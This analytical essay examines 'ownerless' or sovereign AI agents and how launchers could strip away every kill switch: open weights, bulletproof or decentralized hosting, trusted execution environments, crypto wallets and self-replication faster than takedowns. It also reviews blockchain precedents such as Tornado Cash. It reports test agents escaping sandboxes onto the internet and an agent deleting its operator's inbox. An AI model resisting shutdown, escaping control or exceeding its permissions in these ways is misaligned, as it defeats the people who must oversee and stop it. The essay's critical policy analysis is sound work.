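# Designing AI agents to have no owner, so that no one is liable and no one can stop them

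## What makes an AI agent ownerless

An AI agent is ownerless when its launcher, the person or group that set it running, has deliberately arranged for nobody to be accountable for what it does and for nobody to be able to stop it. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that plans and takes actions over many steps, such as browsing websites, writing and running code, sending messages and paying for things. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adds to this definition that agents act "with minimal human oversight". Minimal oversight is now ordinary, but making an agent ownerless takes deliberate work.

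The idea has supporters among blockchain developers. According to *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), they increasingly use the word "self-sovereign" for agents that hold their own cryptographic keys and pay for their own computing. In 2026 researchers in AI safety and security also took up the subject, mostly to ask whether such agents could survive and how much harm they might do. A sovereign agent, in this sense, pays for and maintains its own operation without human help, whatever its launcher's reason for releasing it. A narrower idea is the strategy of launching an agent *because* it will have no owner, so that the launcher escapes liability and the authorities can't shut it down.

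Dean Ball writes in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional that he has met people, "some of them quite well-resourced", who intend to release swarms of such self-sovereign agents. He says some see this as a kind of performance art, while others strongly believe that mere computation can never be unsafe.

### What an ordinary agent runs on

Suppose a freelance programmer sets up an agent to find small coding jobs on an online marketplace, do them and collect the pay. Very little of this agent runs on the programmer's own computer. The AI model runs on its developer's computers, and the agent sends it text over the internet, gets text back and pays by the amount of text. The rest is a loop of ordinary code that turns the model's output into actions and some files that serve as memory, all on a rented server. The agent receives and spends money through a bank card. It also needs accounts for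 email, the marketplace and code storage, each with a password or an access key.

Somebody can stop each of these agents. The model's developer can suspend access, the hosting company can delete the server, the bank can freeze the card and the marketplace can ban the account. The programmer can act faster than any of them by killing the process or changing the passwords. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent like this on the lowest of four levels of independence and calls its termination "trivial". A judge could probably stop it with an order to any one of the four companies, without needing to understand how it works.

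An authority needs only one working switch to stop an agent, so a launcher who wants an unstoppable agent has to remove every switch, dealing separately with the model, the server, the money and the accounts.

### The technologies that replace the switches

The model is the easiest part of an agent to replace. It is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. When a developer publishes that file, the model has *open weights*. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy without permission, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Each copy still runs on hardware that has an owner.

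One answer to that is *bulletproof hosting*, which a company sells on the promise to ignore complaints and legal orders. The seller can still shut the agent down but has promised not to. Another is a *decentralized compute network*, a market in which many independent machine owners rent out computing power, usually for cryptocurrency. In the networks that Hu and Rong describe, programs on a blockchain match each job to a machine and pay its owner for service the owner can prove. If one owner drops the job, another may pick it up.

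If an agent carries its own money on a machine rented from a stranger, the machine's owner could read the agent's memory and copy the key to its wallet. A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is meant to prevent this. It is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Intel, ARM and AMD all offer one, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips extend the idea to the graphics processors on which AI models run. A TEE can also perform remote attestation, which means it produces a cryptographic proof that the code inside matches a known fingerprint. This lets an outsider check which program is running without seeing its secrets.

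Attestation lets a launcher demonstrate a lack of control over the agent. Nobody can check a launcher's claim to have deleted a password. But if the published code creates its own keys inside the sealed area and contains no way to release them, anyone who trusts the chip can conclude that no human ever held them. A TEE cannot keep the machine on, however. The machine's owner can't read the agent but can still unplug it, which makes the keys unavailable unless the agent has arranged for another sealed machine to hold them.

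An ownerless agent can use a cryptocurrency wallet in place of a bank account. The wallet is controlled with a *private key*, a secret number that a program can hold as easily as a person can. The network carries out any valid payment signed with that key. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever has the key controls the funds, whereas a bank relies on verified identity.

The network behind the wallet is a *blockchain*, a shared ledger that many independent computers keep synchronized. It can store payments as well as programs called *smart contracts*, which all the network's computers run. A smart contract can hold money and pay it out according to set rules. Its author decides in advance whether anyone can change it. If the author provides no way to do so, the contract is *immutable*, meaning that no one, including the author, can alter or remove it.

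An AI agent built on a large language model cannot practically run on a blockchain. Every computer in the network repeats every instruction, and a language model performs billions of calculations for each word it writes, so running one there would be prohibitively expensive. It is therefore misleading to describe such agents as "living on the blockchain", as people sometimes do, or as deployed by developers as smart contracts, as Hu and Rong do. The chain holds the agent's funds and perhaps some standing rules. The model runs on a physical machine, which does not share the contract's immunity to being shut down.

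The countermeasure to all these devices is the *takedown*, which stops a program by cutting off something it needs, such as its server, domain, money or model. Each substitute still leaves the program dependent on someone, but it replaces a party who obeys court orders with one who won't, one who can't, or one who is among several thousand.

### Four ties between launcher and agent

The word "ownerless" can mean several things when applied to an AI agent. Four ties connect an agent to whoever launches it: legal ownership, traceability, control and benefit. Any one of these can be missing while the other three remain. Who can switch the agent off is partly a technical matter, and is a separate question from whose agent it is.

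*Legal ownership* means that the law treats a person or company as the owner of the agent and of what it holds, which makes them a natural first defendant. Suppose a launcher announces under their own name that the agent now belongs to no one, but keeps running it from a laptop and spending what it earns. The launcher has given up ownership at most on paper, and a court may ignore the announcement. They still control the agent, receive its earnings and can be identified.

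*Traceability* is the evidence that links the agent to its launcher, such as payment records, logins, or a boast to a friend. A fraudster who runs an agent under a false identity removes only traceability. The fraudster still directs the agent and keeps the money, and any court that learned their name would treat them as its owner.

*Control* is the power to stop, change or direct the agent. *Benefit* is whatever the launcher gets out of it. A university laboratory might run an agent under its own name, keep the off switch and let every cent of the earnings go to charity, in which case the financial benefit has gone and the rest remains. The opposite case, benefit without control, sounds less natural, but Qu and colleagues set out how it could work. They describe three ways of arranging the money between a developer and the copies that an agent makes of itself:

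- With a *shared wallet*, all the copies pay into and draw on one pot that the developer set up. The developer profits, and can also starve the agents by emptying the pot.
- With *independent wallets*, each copy keeps what it earns. The developer has neither income nor leverage.
- With a *dual wallet*, each copy keeps a private wallet for its upkeep and, once the balance passes a threshold, sends part of the surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues call this taxation. The developer has an income and no hand on the switch.

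They expect the shared and taxed versions to appear early, because those versions make money. The four ties are logically separate, but they are hard to cut together in practice. Money that flows back to a launcher can be traced to the launcher, and so can every command the launcher sends. A criminal who wants an income from the agent therefore keeps open the channel that an investigator would most like to find.

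However, a person can benefit from an agent without receiving money. Someone who wants to keep a forbidden text in circulation, or to prove a point about freedom, only needs to learn from the news that the agent has succeeded. The agent sends them nothing that could be traced, so in this respect the design suits an ideologue or an artist far better than a thief.

### Five cases

The definition is easier to judge against cases that people might call ownerless, including one in which every tie holds.

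| Case | Ownership | Traceability | Control | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's unsupervised bot | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Agent whose operator has died | Passes to heirs | Holds | Operator's is gone; the host's remains | Passes to heirs, if anyone |
| Agent that escaped a laboratory | Holds | Holds | Lost for good only if the weights leave | Gone |
| Anonymous but controlled botnet | Holds, in unknown hands | Cut | Holds | Holds |
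| Famous launcher who destroyed the keys | Disclaimed | Holds | Launcher's is cut | May hold |

The hobbyist's bot is the most common and the least ownerless. Krebs on Security (2026) repeats the story of Meta's director of AI safety, whose installation of OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI agent, began mass-deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and "had to RUN" to the computer it was running on, but the computer was hers and it was close by. In a milder example, *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026) was written by an AI agent that maintains a blog from a server in somebody's house. The agent runs unattended, writes every morning without being asked and, by its own account, has edited its own job description, but a man called Steve pays the electricity bill.

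Hu and Rong define autonomy as the degree to which an agent operates without continuous human direction, and sovereignty as the degree to which outsiders cannot terminate it on their own. The two vary independently. A very clever agent on a rented cloud server has plenty of autonomy but no sovereignty, while a program that follows rigid rules on infrastructure nobody can override has the reverse.

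An agent whose operator has died comes closer to being ownerless, but it falls outside the definition if nobody cut its ties on purpose. Qu and colleagues note that an agent that earns enough to cover its expenses may carry on after its operator loses interest or disappears. Most present-day agents would stop when the prepaid server ran out. Until then, the hosting company can still shut the agent down, and the dead person's property, including the wallet, ordinarily passes to heirs who may not know that it exists. Whether the ties were cut on purpose might not matter to a person the agent defrauds, but it matters for blame. In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon*, which Qu and colleagues cite, a program goes on acting after its creator's death and recruits people to commit murder. That program is ownerless because its creator planned it that way.

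An incident that Ball describes in Hyperdimensional comes close to the laboratory escape. Agents under test at OpenAI exploited vulnerabilities in the company's internal testing environment, reached the open internet and got into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human knowing or approving. Scientific American covered a comparable report from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet while attempting a cybersecurity challenge. Ball calls the OpenAI agents rogue but not sovereign. Their weights never left OpenAI's own machines, so someone could have cut the power as a last resort. If an agent did copy its weights elsewhere, the laboratory would lose control of it but would still be the first party sued.

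A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that take orders from an operator. An anonymous operator still owns the botnet and can shut it down at any time, though victims have nobody to sue and people might casually say it has no owner. Police may also be able to shut it down if they find the operator or seize the machines that relay the orders. Anonymity alone can therefore keep victims from holding anyone liable, but it doesn't prevent the system from being stopped.

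Someone may be liable for an agent even if no one can stop it. Suppose a well-known programmer releases an agent on stage, and only the agent holds its keys. The programmer can honestly say that they can't stop it, but everyone knows whom to sue, and being unable to stop the agent may be no defence. Hu and Rong describe a similar lack of control on Spore.fun, a platform whose agents issue their own crypto tokens and spawn new agents. They write that once an agent is running, its original developers can neither terminate it nor reach its private keys.

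An agent is therefore ownerless only if no one can be blamed for it and no one can stop it, and it can meet either condition without the other. The straightforward way to meet both is to combine the last two cases, so that no one can find the person who launched the agent and no one has its keys. Even then, the agent still depends on machine owners, payment networks and others.

### How researchers define sovereign agents

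Three publications from 2026 define something close to this, and they pick out different features.

Qu and colleagues start from economics. Their self-sovereign agent has four properties: it acts without real-time human oversight (operational independence), it gets and spends what it needs without a fixed human sponsor (resource autonomy), it can move or copy itself between infrastructures (persistence), and it can change its own behaviour and tools as conditions change (adaptive capability). An agent acquires these in stages, and each stage removes a way of stopping it. The freelancer's agent is at Level 1. At Level 2 the agent funds itself, which Qu and colleagues write as

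E(R) ≥ C

where E(R) is expected revenue over some period and C is the cost of running the model, the tools, the server, the transaction fees and the failed attempts over the same period. A Level 2 agent can be rich and still die in a minute, because it runs in one place. Level 3 is the answer to that. The agent sets up copies of itself faster than others remove them:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

If ten copies exist, and each day two new ones start while hosting companies delete three, the line dies out in ten days. If three start and two are deleted each day, it grows. Level 4 adds reliable self-modification, so that the agent can change tactics when platforms change their defences. Qu and colleagues call the strategy at this level "launch-and-detach".

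Hu and Rong focus on who can decisively intervene when something must stop, and care little about income as such. They define sovereignty as "the practical absence of unilateral override power" over a system's continued existence. They call it infrastructural sovereignty because an agent gets it from what it runs on. They distinguish six layers, which from bottom to top are the cables and data centres, the internet's protocols, the blockchain, the compute network, the TEE and the agent itself. A layer's *hardness* is how strongly it resists intervention or collapse. Hardness increases when there are more machines and they are more widely spread, when the agent alone holds its keys, when only a wide consensus can change the rules, when money does not depend on one provider, and when no one can edit the code. Past choices that are hard to undo also increase it.

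The most useful part of their account is that hardness comes in degrees. They rate Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media following and a cryptocurrency fortune, as low because one company could suspend its account. They place Spore.fun near the top. Adding up layers like this is a problem, however, because if an agent needs every layer, it is only as hard as the softest one. Hu and Rong partly concede this when they write that an agent remains "vulnerable to failures at any layer". For example, an agent whose wallet no government can seize can still be shut down if it runs on a single machine that the authorities can reach.

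The third definition comes from CNAS's autumn 2026 report *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. According to Hermes's account, *Sovereign Agents* distinguishes two kinds of agent that run outside human control. A *persistent* agent pursues a fixed goal that has an end point, while a *sovereign* agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep its own model and computing running and revise its own directives. Expanded sovereignty adds the abilities to acquire resources, grow a distributed population, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. The agents in the summer's laboratory escapes count as persistent. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) drew the same contrast for a general audience,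 between agents that go rogue on a task and agents that never stop.

These definitions differ on what an agent must be able to do. CNAS requires that it revise its own directives, while Qu and colleagues deliberately consider only agents that keep the top-level goals their developers gave them and adapt only the means. Hu and Rong define sovereignty almost entirely as resistance to being shut down, which CNAS treats as an optional feature. An agent that only reposted one banned document from infrastructure nobody could override would be sovereign for Hu and Rong, too simple for Qu and colleagues, and at most persistent for CNAS.

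A persistent agent is enough for the strategy of ownerlessness. A launcher who wants to harass an enemy or keep a market open doesn't need an agent with its own ambitions, and may prefer one without them. The three definitions of sovereignty cover only the agent and its surroundings, not whether anyone knows who launched it or whether that person is answerable. An agent could therefore meet all three definitions while its launcher was on trial. Qu and colleagues do note that reliable attribution is difficult when a developer releases agents with independent wallets and minimal control, but they present this as a likely consequence of sovereignty, not as part of its definition.

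Qu and colleagues write that persistence makes shutdown "by any single actor practically difficult", and Hu and Rong use the term "unilateral". Neither wording implies that several parties acting together would fail to stop the agent. The claim that *no one* can stop it is much stronger than these definitions.

### The strategy as six premises

Set out as an argument, the case for launching an ownerless agent has six premises:

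1. The law needs a person to hold responsible.
2. The launcher can stay untraceable.
3. The launcher can truly give up control.
4. No one else can stop the agent.
5. The agent can sustain itself.
6. The launcher still gets what they wanted.

If all six are true, the launcher gets the result, faces no consequences for it and need not worry that anyone will undo it. If one is false, what the launcher loses depends on which one. Without the fifth, for instance, the agent is only a nuisance that will eventually stop running.

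The first premise is harder to establish than it looks. Nobody can sue a program or put it on trial, as Hu and Rong emphasize. They go through their layers one by one and find a respectable reason not to hold the cable company, the blockchain's computers, the machine owner or the chip maker responsible for what the agent does. Accountability, they conclude, "systematically evaporates". But they pass over the person who launched the agent, and launching it was a specific act. The strategy works only if the law cannot hold anyone liable for the launch, which is a much larger claim than that it cannot hold the software liable. Elsewhere in the paper, Hu and Rong allow that regulators might identify and sanction the people who deploy a rogue agent and still be unable to stop it.

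The strategy therefore comes in two versions. A launcher in hiding relies on the second premise and hardly needs the first, since a law that nobody can enforce is little threat. A launcher who acts openly, like the programmer on stage, has given up the second premise and depends entirely on the first and third, hoping that losing control of the agent ends their responsibility for it. Qu and colleagues mainly have the launcher in hiding in mind when they reply to the objection that liability will deter people. They say the objection assumes an owner who is identifiable and stays accountable, and that some people act from ideology or malice and don't much care about the law.

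On the fifth premise, Ball points out that AI agents, unlike most other software, cost real money to run. A computer virus runs on its victims' machines at almost no cost, whereas an agent built on a large model needs a great deal of computing for every step, and somebody has to supply it. A takedown can start with the customers an agent earns from or the suppliers it pays, so the fifth premise bears on the fourth.

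The sixth conflicts with the third, because once the launcher has no control, nobody can correct the agent when it begins to do something the launcher never wanted. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that crime pays better than honest work and drift towards it, even if its developer never intended that. The people whom Ball met might not object, since performance art can allow for some surprises. But someone who launched an agent to fund a cause may well object on reading that it has been defrauding pensioners in the cause's name, and can do no more about it than the police can.

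The argument depends on all six premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, all six would be true only about 26 percent of the time. These figures are illustrative, and the premises are plainly not independent. The following sections test the premises, starting with the part of the design that has the longest record, the smart contract that its own author cannot remove.

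## Immutable smart contracts as a precedent

Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, launched in 2015, and programmers have since used it to release programs that they cannot stop. Although these programs are not AI agents and most do routine tasks, such as swapping one token for another, they are the best test of the third premise, that a launcher can give up control, because the code is public and anyone can check what power its author kept.

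### How an author gives up control, or only seems to

An author puts a contract on Ethereum by sending the network a transaction that contains the code. The network gives the contract an address, and its computers run the code whenever somebody sends a transaction to that address. An author who wants to keep control of the contract has to write that control into the code before sending it.

Many smart contracts let someone keep control after launch, because contracts hold money and programmers make mistakes. The simplest way is an owner's key. The contract stores one address and lets only that address use certain functions, such as pausing withdrawals or raising a fee. A *proxy* gives its owner more power. Users send their money to a contract that has almost no rules of its own and looks up the address of a second contract, which contains the rules. Whoever holds the upgrade key can replace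 that address with another. This can change the rules for users' money overnight without editing any code or changing the address users know, so a developer can truthfully call the code immutable while still being in charge of it.

A contract's author can permanently give up control by sending a transaction that replaces the owner's address with one for which nobody has a private key, by convention a string of zeros. Reversing this would require the owner's signature, which nobody can now produce. The transaction stays on the public ledger, so outsiders can verify it themselves. But to confirm that nobody retains control, they must also read every function in the contract and every other contract it relies on.

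In November 2017, hundreds of people lost access to the ether (Ethereum's currency) in their wallets. The wallets, made by a company called Parity, all relied on code in one shared contract. That contract had no owner, and the first person to claim ownership would get it. In August, an outside programmer had recommended that Parity initialize the contract, which would have given it an owner, but the company saw this as only a convenience and had not yet done it. A user claimed ownership and triggered the contract's self-destruct function. The wallets were intact, but the code they relied on was gone, and about 514,000 ether has been stuck in them ever since.

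Putting the upgrade key under the control of a vote is a subtler way to look ownerless. The voters form a *decentralized autonomous organization*, or DAO, whose members hold tokens and whose contracts carry out whatever a majority of the voting tokens decides. No single person holds the key, but anyone who gathers enough tokens can control it, which is easier because turnout is often low. The vote also gives a court a group to rule against, as the US derivatives regulator showed when it sued Ooki DAO, a trading platform run by its token holders.

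### The DAO

The most famous of these organizations was The DAO, an investment fund in the form of a smart contract. In the spring of 2016, people sent it about 12 million ether, worth some $150 million and roughly a seventh of all ether then in existence, and received tokens that let them vote on what to fund. It had no manager, and nobody, including the German programmers who wrote most of the code, had a switch that would halt it.

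On 17 June 2016 a thief began to drain The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. Token holders who wanted to leave could withdraw their share of the money, but the contract sent the ether before reducing their balance. The thief wrote a contract that responded to each payment by requesting another before the balance changed, and so collected the same share over and over. The thief took about 3.6 million ether, worth at least $50 million even after the price crashed on the news. Volunteers who wanted to save the rest had no way to stop the contract, so they used the same flaw to drain the remaining ether before the thief could return for it.

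The DAO's rules required the stolen ether to stay in an offshoot of the fund for several weeks before anyone could spend it, which gave Ethereum's developers time to argue. A blockchain's contents are whatever its computers agree on, so its rules change if enough people install software with different ones. The developers wrote a version that would move the ether from The DAO and its offshoots, at a set block, to a new contract where investors could collect refunds. In a poll weighted by holdings, about 87 percent of the vote was in favour, but holders of only about 5 percent of all ether took part. The change, which programmers call a *hard fork*, took effect on 20 July. People who thought it a betrayal kept running the old software, and the thief kept the stolen ether on their chain, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

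*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), an essay in speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, cites this episode to show how hard it is to stop a contract, since halting one "required a contested hard fork of the entire network". The fork worked, so it was possible to stop The DAO. No single party could do it, though, and the people who could had to act together, in public, and split their own currency.

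Ethereum's users have not intervened again in a case of this kind. In a 2018 poll, ether holders opposed a proposal to release the frozen Parity wallets. When thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, some prominent traders called for a rollback, but Ethereum's developers dismissed the idea. The conditions in 2016 were unusual. The network was a year old, a large part of its money was at stake, many of the people deciding were among the victims, and the thief could not yet spend the stolen ether. An AI agent with a few thousand dollars could rely on Ethereum's users not to intervene, but probably not if it came to hold a seventh of their currency.

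### How the developers of Tornado Cash let go

Tornado Cash is the closest thing so far to a full test of the strategy, because its developers gave up control, the US government tried to stop the program, and courts have had to rule on the legal consequences. It is a *mixer*, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Roman Storm, Roman Semenov, Alexey Pertsev and others launched it on Ethereum in 2019.

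Blockchain payments are public, so a person who pays from a wallet that others can link to them exposes everything else that wallet has done. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) explains how Tornado Cash addresses this. A user pays a fixed sum, say 1 ether, into a shared pool, together with a mathematical fingerprint of a secret number, which the contract adds to a list. Later the user asks for 1 ether from a new address and submits a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the contract that the user knows the secret behind one of the listed fingerprints without revealing which. Everybody pays in the same sums because a deposit of 37.2 ether followed by a withdrawal of 37.2 ether would be easy to match. The privacy also depends on how many people use the pool, and a pool with only one user hides nothing.

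A new address holds no ether to pay the network's fee, and sending it some would create the link that the user wants to avoid. Independent operators called *relayers* therefore submit the withdrawal, pay the fee and keep a small cut.

At first the developers could change the pools. They gave up this power in May 2020, after what they called a trusted setup ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Zero-knowledge proofs of this type rely on public numbers made from secret ones, and anyone who knew all the secrets could forge withdrawals. Each participant added a secret, so the pools would be safe as long as at least one of them discarded theirs. The developers then installed the result and replaced their own address with one that nobody controls. At least twenty contracts, including the pools, became immutable. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, treats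 the ceremony itself as the surrender of control, but strictly speaking the developers surrendered it when they replaced their address.

The parts the founders built later could be changed. They created a token, TORN, and a DAO whose members could vote on optional features but not on the pools. A changeable contract kept a register of relayers, who had to put up TORN to join. For most relayed withdrawals, the contract collected a fee and passed it to holders who had locked up their tokens to vote, which most holders never did. The plan for the token reserved 30 percent for the founding developers and early supporters. The founders had given up control of the pools, which handled the money, but they still stood to profit from the system as a whole and had never hidden their names.

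An attack in May 2023 showed the limits of the DAO's control over Tornado Cash. The attacker got a disguised proposal through the DAO's vote, gained more votes than all the other members combined, and briefly controlled the DAO. The attacker could take the tokens that members had locked up in order to vote, but could do nothing to the pools.

### The sanctions and *Van Loon*

On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, blacklisted Tornado Cash, barring Americans from dealing with it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), put the sum laundered since 2019 at more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a hacking team that works for North Korea. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with Willett's opinion, in which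 nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering. The Treasury also said that Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls". By then nobody could have imposed controls on the pools, though the developers could have imposed them on their website.

A blacklist entry normally describes a person or a company, but the notice on Tornado Cash from OFAC (2022) gave a website and a list of blockchain addresses. The designation covered 37 smart contracts. OFAC replaced it three months later with one that described Tornado Cash as an entity organized through its DAO and listed 53 Ethereum addresses.

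Six users sued, including one who had used the mixer to hide a donation to Ukraine from Russian hackers. They lost in a Texas trial court but won in November 2024 at the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The sanctions relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett, writing for all three judges, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner must have at least some dominion over it, above all the power to keep others out. An immutable pool fails this test because no one can keep anyone out of it, and the North Koreans could go on using it even under the sanctions.

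OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature", and the Treasury argued that the pools were both. The trial judge had compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to whoever puts in a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock, unplug or destroy it, and who is the other party to each sale. A smart contract has no other party, so he did not consider the pools contracts, despite the name. He also rejected the claim that they are a service, because he thought a service requires human effort and the pools are only a tool that someone might use to provide one.

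By giving up control of the code, the developers put it beyond a power that presidents use against foreign banks and arms dealers. But the ruling was narrow. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organization could be sanctioned, and it did not change the status of the contracts that could still be altered. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, in which case the court's reasoning would not seem to protect them. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* adds that some legislation requires a DAO's contracts to be upgradable, which may expose them to sanctions again. Willett also acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of uncontrollable technology and said that fixing the statute was a job for Congress, which could change the result with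 a short amendment.

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. The law firm Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* reports that the department argued this made the case moot, and the users objected that it could not escape a judgment that way. The judge agreed with the users in April 2025 and barred the government from enforcing the designation. Semenov, however, is a person, and he stayed on the list. OFAC's notice (2025) removed one ground for sanctioning him, concerning cyber attacks, and kept the other, concerning North Korea.

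### What the sanctions did to an unstoppable program

The pools kept working after the sanctions, but most people stopped using them. Before the sanctions, Cristodaro and colleagues counted an average of more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week on Ethereum. On BNB Smart Chain, another blockchain with its own copy of the mixer, weekly transactions often passed 4,000. Within a month of the sanctions, activity had fallen by more than 90 percent on every chain they studied. It settled in the low hundreds a week on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain and had not recovered by June 2025, three months after the delisting.

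Other studies found slightly smaller declines. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that daily deposits fell by about 83 percent. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) found that transactions fell by about 72 percent.

The studies disagree about how much money stayed in the mixer. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ether before the sanctions and lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues found that the value in every pool except the largest recovered to above its earlier level. The largest pool, which takes deposits of 100 ether, holds most of the money, and this explains part of the difference. But Cristodaro and colleagues' own totals of deposits and withdrawals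 up to June 2025 imply that the four pools still held about 148,000 ether, far more than a third of 200,000. Unless the totals are wrong, a good deal of money must have come back, and the mixer declined less than the number of transactions suggests.

Cristodaro and colleagues conclude that legal and reputational signals alone can disable such a tool. Their data can't quite carry the word "alone", because in the same days other companies were cutting off the parts of Tornado Cash that they could reach:

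- The website, through which most people used the pools, went offline. Copies of it survived elsewhere for those who knew where to look.
- GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, removed the project's repository and suspended its developers' accounts. It restored the code in September, after the Treasury explained that Americans could still read and publish it.
- Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, froze the USDC at the blacklisted addresses.
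- Infura and Alchemy, companies that connect wallets to Ethereum, blocked requests to the mixer.
- Relayers had names on a register and fees to lose, and dealing with Americans had become dangerous for them.

Some determined users got around all of this. By 1 October 2022, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, 487 addresses had deposited ether worth about $63 million since the sanctions, and only 75 of them had used the mixer before. The rest may have belonged to new users or to existing users with new addresses, which are free to create. However, each user who left weakened the privacy of those who stayed, because they had a smaller crowd to hide in.

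Sanctions could also work through the network itself, because a transaction takes effect only when somebody includes it in a block. Ethermine, which had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped processing them. Since September 2022, specialized firms called *builders* have assembled most of Ethereum's blocks. Brownworth and colleagues found that builders overall did not exclude Tornado Cash, and the share of blocks that included its transactions generally rose. But some large builders began to refuse these transactions after the trial court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, and from then on two builders produced over half of the blocks that included them. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees than others, so the builders that kept including them weren't doing it for the money. If a few more builders had refused, withdrawals would have become slow, but blocking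 them altogether would have required everyone who builds blocks to refuse.

### The developers in court

Giving up control protected the developers of Tornado Cash much less than it protected the code. Dutch investigators arrested Pertsev in Amsterdam two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He argued that Tornado Cash ran by itself and that he could not keep criminals out. The judges answered that it ran as he and his co-founders had designed it, and that they should have built in a way to act against abuse if they had wanted one. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left prison under electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

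American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Storm's lawyers argued that he could not be transmitting money he did not control. The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, let the case go ahead and held that the offence does not require control of the customers' funds. On 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could try him on those again. In September 2025 Storm asked the judge to set aside the conviction. Semenov has not stood trial.

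Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said the division would not approve new charges of this type where software is truly decentralized and no third party has custody and control of users' assets. This policy again gives developers a reason to give up control, but the next attorney general can drop it.

Both prosecutions drew on what the developers did around the pools, such as running the website, organizing the relayers and promoting a token that rose in value with use. They leave open what would happen to somebody who published an immutable contract, kept nothing and never touched it again. The Dutch court's reasoning would also apply to that person, because the court treated the lack of an off switch as the defendant's own choice, but the American verdict might not. A programmer who hopes that being unable to stop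 an agent ends all responsibility for it is relying on an argument that the Dutch court has already rejected in nearly those words.

### Contracts that pay for crimes

The Tornado Cash developers said they were building a privacy tool, but *The Ring of Gyges* (2016), by Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi, examines smart contracts written for crime. Criminals who deal with strangers risk being cheated whether they pay first or deliver first, and any middleman might be a swindler or a police officer. A smart contract could replace the middleman by locking up a reward and releasing it only on proof that the job is done. Juels, Kosba and Shi argued that such contracts were already practical for buying leaked secrets and stolen cryptographic keys, and that versions for arson or murder were conceivable.

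Physical crimes are harder for a smart contract to verify. A contract can check a mathematical proof that a stolen key is genuine, but it cannot detect whether a building has burned down. For that it has to rely on an *oracle*, a service run by somebody outside the contract that supplies it with facts about the world.

The violent version has not led to any publicly documented crime. Shortly after Augur, a betting platform on Ethereum, opened in 2018, users set up wagers on whether Donald Trump and other public figures would die by the end of the year, but the stakes were tiny and nothing came of them. Smart contracts have, however, been used for financial crime. Forsage, a pyramid scheme that ran on them from 2020, took in more than $300 million. Its contracts automatically paid earlier investors with later ones' money, in public view. American prosecutors charged its founders in February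 2023, six months before they charged Storm and Semenov. Thieves who trick people into signing away their cryptocurrency now commonly use contracts that immediately split the takings between the swindler and the software's developer, so that neither has to trust the other. Juels, Kosba and Shi foresaw this arrangement, though here it serves a lesser crime.

### What does not carry over to an AI agent

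A smart contract can be permanent because its author pays only once, to publish it. After that, users pay a fee each time they use it, and between uses it does nothing. The Tornado Cash pools lasted through two and a half years of sanctions without anyone maintaining them. An AI agent can't lie dormant like this and keep acting, because somebody has to keep paying for its model to run.

A smart contract can sit unused for decades and still run, but an agent survives only if someone keeps paying to store its model, its memory and the code that joins them. Hu and Fangting write that an agent cannot die but only go bankrupt, and that anyone who tops up its wallet decades later revives it. They are right that the wallet would still work, but if nobody has paid for the storage, adding money will not bring the agent back.

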